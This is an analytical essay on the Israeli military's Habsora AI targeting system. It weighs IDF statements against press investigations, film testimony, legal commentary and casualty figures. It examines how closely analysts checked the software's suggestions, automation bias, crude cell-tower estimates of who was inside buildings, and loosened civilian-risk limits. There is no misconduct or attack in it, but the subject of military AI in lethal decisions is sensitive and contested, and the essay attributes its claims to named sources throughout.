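The official also said that the IDF does not use AI to produce lists of targets. That seems hard to reconcile with the IDF's post of 2 November 2023, which said that Habsora allowed the use of automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements may use "target" differently. In the IDF's later usage, an object that Habsora suggests is not a target until an analyst has identified it as one, so a list of buildings produced by the software would not yet be a list of targets.

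### The seven points of 1 October

The IDF published its formal response on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes its seven points. In the third, which most concerns Habsora, the IDF states that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF". It adds that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets and that operational commanders decide whether to strike them. This restates the IDF's June 2024 position more briefly, and the word "independently" again allows for software that proposes targets for people to approve.

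The IDF also said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza in which it expected 500 civilian deaths "or anything close to that number". It denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. A person in the film puts that number at 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The IDF (2025) had already denied to the New York Times that officers had sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians in each strike.

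The military official had explained the film's figures to Oseran by saying that the witness had probably confused a permission with a threshold for more senior approval. The Jerusalem Post likewise reported that when the IDF sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, the formula is not meant to lead to automatic approval. So the IDF does seem to use numbers of some kind, and the dispute is about their effect. The same figure could be a threshold in the written order and a permission in practice, if commanders rarely refused a strike that fell below it. Even if approval is never automatic, a commander could have approved a strike expected to kill 200 people after assessing it individually.

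The remaining four points are further from Habsora:

- IDF directives distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibit intentional strikes on civilians.
- Lavender assists analysts and is not a database of people approved for attack.
- An evacuation warning does not allow the IDF to disregard the civilians who stay behind.
- The IDF assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

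i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports a longer version of the response. In it, the IDF complained that the filmmakers had not put the allegations to it before publication and had refused to give it a copy. It therefore relied on a representative who had attended a screening, along with press reports and the directors' own statements. It noted that the film gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, and cites no directives or records. Those omissions do make the individual stories very hard for an outsider to check, and equally hard for the IDF to refute one by one.

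### What the civilian estimate is for

The IDF finds it paradoxical that the film treats its estimates of civilian harm as evidence of indifference, when the law requires such assessments. In the Jerusalem Post article on the film's claims, cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott develops the point with the example of a building that has another structure on one side and open ground on the other. Attacking it from the right direction can keep the neighbouring structure out of the blast. AI can help compare the options, and Rott says the purpose is to minimise the damage.

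The law requires an attacker to consider expected civilian harm, so making an estimate cannot count against the IDF. But an army needs the same estimate whether it wants to reduce the deaths or only to confirm that they are within a limit. The Post article says the more important dispute is over what the limits were, how reliable the estimates were, and what happened when a strike came close to a limit. Rott's example also concerns software for planning an attack, and the IDF does not describe Habsora as estimating collateral damage.

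### The Guardian's reply

The Guardian, which produced the film with James Wilson, released it free online on 7 December 2026. According to i24NEWS, the newspaper disputes the claim that the witnesses knew only the early stages. It says that some took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

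The official told Oseran that all the witnesses had served in the first stage, but the IDF had earlier said that nobody could verify whether they had served at all. It could hardly know their posts without knowing who they were. By 1 October the IDF Spokesperson's Unit had retreated to saying that the witnesses "usually" refer to the initial stages, which is compatible with the Guardian's claim that some of them went beyond those stages.

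The Guardian is defending its own film, and readers cannot inspect the classified documents it mentions. But if its account is right, the IDF's main objection does not apply to the witnesses whose testimony about approvals matters most. The officer who says he gave clearance to bomb may be one of them, though he may have meant only that he confirmed the intelligence before someone else approved the strike.

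### The case that outside lawyers make

Some lawyers outside the IDF have reached similar conclusions. *Beyond the Headlines*, a February 2024 Lieber Institute article, argues that commentary about "mass assassinations" is based on misunderstandings of how the military functions. *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), a survey of expert responses for the same institute, quotes Israeli experts who place Habsora and Lavender at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target.

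The legal argument rests on the law of war, which regulates attacks and holds people responsible for them. The law judges attacks by the standard of a reasonable military commander, who has to be a human being, so a system that attacked buildings on its own would have no legal justification. The IDF says Habsora only suggests where an analyst should look, and the law does not prescribe how a military finds the places it investigates. Habsora's suggestions can be wrong, as an informer's tip can, and an attack becomes unlawful if people act on either without doing what they feasibly can to verify it. Keeping people in charge also means that someone can answer for a wrong decision.

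The duty to verify targets may even favour using such software, because it could give a commander relevant intelligence about a building that an analyst would have missed. This argument would be more persuasive if the IDF had said that Habsora also looks for evidence that a building is civilian. The IDF's description mentions only signs of military affiliation, so the analyst apparently has to look for contrary evidence.

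The lawyers' case answers the charge that using AI is enough to make the strikes unlawful. Whether a particular strike was lawful still depends on how well people checked the system's suggestion, and most of the seven stages have other purposes. The planners choose a weapon, the legal advisers review the plan, and the commander weighs the expected harm against the advantage. All of them probably rely on the target file for the claim that the building is, for example, a Hamas command post. Only the analyst, the verifying officer and perhaps whoever makes the last check before the strike test that claim directly. If the analyst and the verifying officer get it wrong, the legal advisers and the commander can do their own work carefully and still approve an attack on a civilian home.

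## Where the two accounts part and what the evidence shows

Both sides agree that the software suggests targets and that a person approves them. +972 reported that the system generated targets almost automatically and that a person then reviewed them briefly. The IDF denies that AI selects targets autonomously, but this does not address much of the report. Human Rights Watch, one of the system's harsher critics, also accepts that Habsora is not an autonomous weapon and that a person decides separately whether to attack. The two sides disagree about how complete the software's proposals are, how closely people examine them, and whether the process reduces harm to civilians.

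### What the software gives the analyst

In November 2023 the IDF wrote that Habsora allowed it to "produce targets". The current version of the IDF's June 2024 statement says that Habsora and Lavender cannot "select or generate targets on their own". Both can be true if the IDF now uses "target" only for something an analyst has identified. The phrase "on their own" would also be accurate if the software did most of the work of selecting or generating a target before a person accepted the result.

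But the wordings differ on how much work is left for the analyst. If a recommendation can be a "complete match" with an analyst's identification, the software is doing the same task as the analyst, which is to identify whether a building is a target. In the later statement, Habsora only suggests where the analyst should "focus his or her research", which is more like a tip. The analyst has to build a case from a tip, but may only have to check a nearly complete case for errors.

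The Washington Post's investigation from the end of 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, fits the 2023 wording better. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, who described hundreds of algorithms that each make a narrow prediction from material such as intercepted calls or satellite images. These predictions feed into Habsora, which analysts can query for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other objects. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Another former official described the idea as training AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer".

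In *Israel's Targeting AI*, an earlier RUSI commentary on the system, Noah Sylvia doubted that Habsora could do this. The software would have to take in many kinds of data, judge how reliable each item was and combine them into a usable target file, which would put it far ahead of anything other militaries had deployed. He thought it more likely that the software found patterns and people created the targets. The Post's account makes the more capable version easier to believe, because in it no single program had to do everything. In his later RUSI commentary, Sylvia wrote that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many of his assumptions.

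The IDF also says that the tools produce only intelligence that an analyst could reach without them. This is literally true of the fabric, since the photographs were already in the IDF's files. But an analyst would rarely have time to compare thousands of photographs by hand, so the software probably finds objects that the IDF would have missed. That is a good reason to use it, and also a reason to think of it as more than a filing system.

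Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, reads the IDF's description more favourably in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He compares Habsora to a system that "connects the dots" and says analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind each suggestion, but he also says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses Habsora. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the general assumption that such tools are benign aids. Even a tool that only makes suggestions influences which buildings analysts examine.

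How the developers trained Habsora is less clear. Human Rights Watch thinks Habsora likely uses "positive unlabeled learning", a method it identified in a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200 about a tool for finding people. Developers using this method give the software some confirmed examples and many more unlabelled cases, and it searches the unlabelled cases for ones that resemble the examples. This would fit JINSA's finding that the IDF had kept no record of rejected targets, but Habsora's use of the method is only an inference. If it is right, the developers could have calculated a false alarm rate only if someone had checked a sample of the unlabelled buildings, because the training data would not have shown which of them were civilian.

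The IDF could settle most of this dispute by releasing a few redacted examples of what an analyst sees on screen, including any score and the reasons for it, alongside the target file the analyst then wrote.

### What the rules required and what people did

Almost everything the IDF has published about the human check describes the rules for it. Three officers told the New York Times that some units had treated people as confirmed militants simply because Lavender listed them. The IDF replied in January 2025 that it was unaware of such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that it could not examine claims from anonymous sources. That is a reasonable reply to an anonymous claim, but a rule against a practice is weak evidence that nobody did it, especially in the first weeks of a war.

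According to the Washington Post's sources, analysts before the war had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it entered the target bank. The Post's sources said about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. Many of the analysts had to vet suggestions from Habsora and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours. For Lavender, the sources said, the IDF reduced the required human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one, and soldiers sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. The Post does not report a similar relaxation for buildings.

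These figures can be used to check the common argument that the IDF struck too many targets for anyone to have reviewed them properly. The IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. The table shows how many analysts working eight-hour days the IDF would have needed to review that many targets.

| Time spent on each target | Hours of review a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
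| 3 minutes | about 22 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 430 | 54 |
| 5 hours | 2,150 | about 270 |
| A full eight-hour day | 3,440 | 430 |

So a staff of 300 could have given every target several hours if they had all spent their shifts on review. They almost certainly did not, because the centre had other work. Analysts also had to examine suggestions they rejected and targets the IDF never struck. The IDF has not published how many people reviewed targets, and 300 is an anonymous estimate for the early days.

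Other facts reduce the amount of review the war required. Troops under fire from a building do not need Habsora to identify it as a military objective, as Schmitt notes, and some targets were already in the target bank. The number is uncertain. Ynetnews reported several thousand, while the New York Times, according to Common Dreams, described a database of hundreds of militants and military sites that the air force "raced through". If the directorate added about 150 targets a day, as Ynetnews also reported, 19 analysts could have spent an hour on each.

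The pace of the bombing therefore proves neither side right. In his later commentary, Sylvia argued that the "sheer number of targets" supports the claim that people did not analyse each one thoroughly. The arithmetic weakens this inference, because a fairly small staff could have kept up. His other reasons for expecting a shallow review (pressure to approve many targets, tiredness and automation bias) apply whatever the size of the staff.

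Even a three-minute check is hard to judge without knowing what the analyst was looking at. Schmitt points out that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly. Three minutes would be far too short for a flat whose link to Hamas depends on phone records and an informer. The average time per target wouldn't show this difference, so it would be more useful to know the time spent on each type of target, especially homes.

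#### The lawyers' share

*Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article by Christopher Elliott for the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes a similar calculation for legal review. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott used an estimate by Tal Mimran, the former government adviser on targeting, that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts and other duties, he guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. That would leave each lawyer roughly 17 minutes per target, and Elliott found it implausible that they could review targets diligently that quickly.

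Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that trained commanders can apply the law themselves. He also called it conjecture that lawyers did not review each target adequately. He is right about the law, and Elliott's figure of ten lawyers is partly a guess. But Elliott replied that Israel itself relies on legal review to defend its air strikes as lawful. Legal review is also one of the seven stages in the procedure that the IDF described in 2026. If lawyers skipped some files in October 2023, the strikes could still have been lawful, but the IDF's account of its safeguards would be wrong for those strikes. Lawyers may also have reviewed many of these targets before the war, which would have left them less to do once it began.

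Elliott thinks the two accounts fit together because the IDF describes what the tools are designed to do, while the anonymous sources describe how soldiers used them under pressure. This is probably the best explanation for much of the disagreement. But it does not establish how common the careless use was, and Elliott's conclusion that the tools became "an accelerant" for collective revenge goes well beyond what his figures support.

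#### Would a person have disagreed?

Human Rights Watch says studies of automation bias have found people relying on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The Lieber Institute article that Mimran co-wrote defends Habsora against its critics but concedes that automation bias is hard to avoid during intense fighting. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a misleadingly high confidence score could also anchor a commander's judgment, leading the commander to give later doubts too little weight. Her article is mainly about Lavender, and Habsora may not show its users a score.

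Schmitt thinks the opposite error is also common, because analysts and commanders often trust their own experience more than a machine and may ignore good information from it. Elliott reports Mimran's claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposed. It is impossible to tell whether this was a working safeguard or a rare exception without knowing how often it happened.

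According to the Post, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official said. Commanders who did not know that a finding came from software could hardly have favoured it for that reason, but they also could not have examined it more sceptically, so any correction for the software's known weaknesses had to come from the analysts.

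The IDF's logs could show how long analysts spent on each suggestion, how many they rejected, and whether they rejected fewer after October 2023. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the suggestions were good or that the analysts deferred to the system. A better test would be to mix some suggestions known to be wrong into the analysts' normal work and count how many they caught.

### Whether Habsora reduced civilian harm

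The IDF claims that better information makes the targeting process more accurate, but this claim is about individual decisions. Total harm to civilians also depends on the number of strikes. A tool that halves the average harm per strike still increases the total if it more than doubles the number of strikes. Ben Daniel writes that this happened before, when Israeli bombs became more accurate and the number of unintended deaths grew because precision became an argument for using more force.

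The right comparison is with the strikes the IDF would have carried out in the same war without Habsora. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the target bank ran low and that AI refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. If so, the bombing would probably have slowed without the software, at least for a while. Blaise Misztal of JINSA told the Post that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. This is also possible, though the war had already lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark.

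#### The dispute inside the IDF

Intelligence officers had argued about the quality of AI-derived intelligence for years before the war. According to the Post, an internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret important slang, and two people said that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Meanwhile, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and expanded its engineering staff to 60 percent of the unit, so fewer people could notice such mistakes.

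The IDF told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives, and that the better it can compile information, the more accurate the process is. Compiling information better improves accuracy only if the information is sound. If software misreads an intercepted call and combines it with weak evidence about the same building, the result may look better supported than either item justifies. But the audit tested language tools, and some of their errors may have been corrected using satellite images or human sources before an analyst accepted a target. The audit also shows that the IDF was measuring the accuracy of at least some of its systems, though the IDF has not published the results.

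Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told Brumfiel that AI systems have such high error rates that automating targets with them is "really not far from indiscriminate targeting". Her argument relies on the record of AI in other fields. That record is a good reason to demand evidence of accuracy before anyone uses such a system, but it does not show how often Habsora was wrong or whether analysts would have been wrong less often without it.

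#### Counting the people in a building

A soldier told the Post about a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. To estimate how many people were still there, his unit inferred the number of people in a district from the phones connected to a nearby cell tower. It then divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed people whose phones were switched off or out of power, and children who had no phone.

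Human Rights Watch makes a similar criticism, saying that cell tower data locates phones only roughly and became worse after Israel cut Gaza's power lines. In May 2024 it found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The figures, apparently published by mistake, matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm what the IDF used them for. If planners relied on such figures, they could have approved a strike on a full building believing it was nearly empty.

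In its January 2025 response to the Times, the IDF answered the criticism of its reliance on evacuation rates. It said that its methods had "high accuracy rates", but gave no figures, and that it used whatever information was reasonably available. It also accepted that officers could not feasibly use some measures for assessing casualties in certain phases of the war, and said that this did not violate the law. The IDF may be right about the law, but its admission weakens the claim that the technology reduced civilian harm in practice, because good casualty estimates are one of the main ways it could do so.

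These errors came from other tools, since Schmitt says Habsora does not estimate collateral damage. Even if Habsora pointed to the right building, the IDF could still have badly misjudged who was inside.

#### The looser limits

A New York Times investigation of 26 December 2024 found that, straight after the Hamas attack, the IDF let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on many kinds of military target even when as many as 20 civilians were at risk (Reuters, *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*). In earlier wars, officers could risk up to five civilians, and on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same investigation. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose and vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that it had consistently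 followed the law, according to Country News.

In its longer reply, the IDF said, as it later did about *NAZA*, that who may approve a strike depends on such numbers. It added that it had never authorised an attack solely to kill a single Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. This statement does not cover attacks on commanders who were with lower-ranking militants in important military infrastructure. The IDF says it carried out such attacks despite the possibility of multiple casualties because of the military advantage it expected.

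The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the change, arguing that a threshold is not a quota and that armies normally delegate more authority in a large ground war. It also says that the Times ignored proposed attacks that commanders cancelled. But the article accepts that the IDF let tactical commanders approve strikes with more expected civilian deaths than before. Looser limits would probably increase civilian deaths even if every strike was lawful and every commander decided carefully.

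The IDF loosened its limits just as it needed thousands of new targets and had software to help find them, so each change probably added to the effect of the other.

#### What the totals can show

By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths and 171,000 injuries, according to Ben Daniel. Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 deaths the month before. UN satellite analysis found roughly 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes how the Times used the monitoring group's data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

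These figures show how destructive the war was, but they cannot isolate Habsora's effect. The ministry's total does not separate civilians from fighters, and it includes people killed in strikes that did not involve Habsora. The IDF also changed its casualty limits and its use of warnings during the same weeks. For the same reasons, a lower death toll later in the war would not prove that the software had begun to protect civilians. The Times reported that the IDF tightened its rules again in November 2023, and Sylvia attributes the slower rate of deaths mainly to international pressure.

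To measure Habsora's effect, investigators would need a record for each strike of whether Habsora had suggested the target, what the analyst concluded, how many civilian deaths the IDF expected and how many people died. They could then compare strikes on targets Habsora suggested to strikes on similar targets it did not suggest, under the same casualty limits. They would also need to estimate how many strikes would never have happened without the software, because comparing individual strikes would not measure the increase in their number.

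The IDF may have some of these records, since it says a separate unit reviews strikes afterward. Sylvia saw no sign in 2024 that the IDF was learning from them, and cited +972's report that the army had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the military detailed questions about its digital tools that May and had received no answer by September. The organization called for an impartial investigation into whether, and to what extent, the tools had contributed to unlawful harm.
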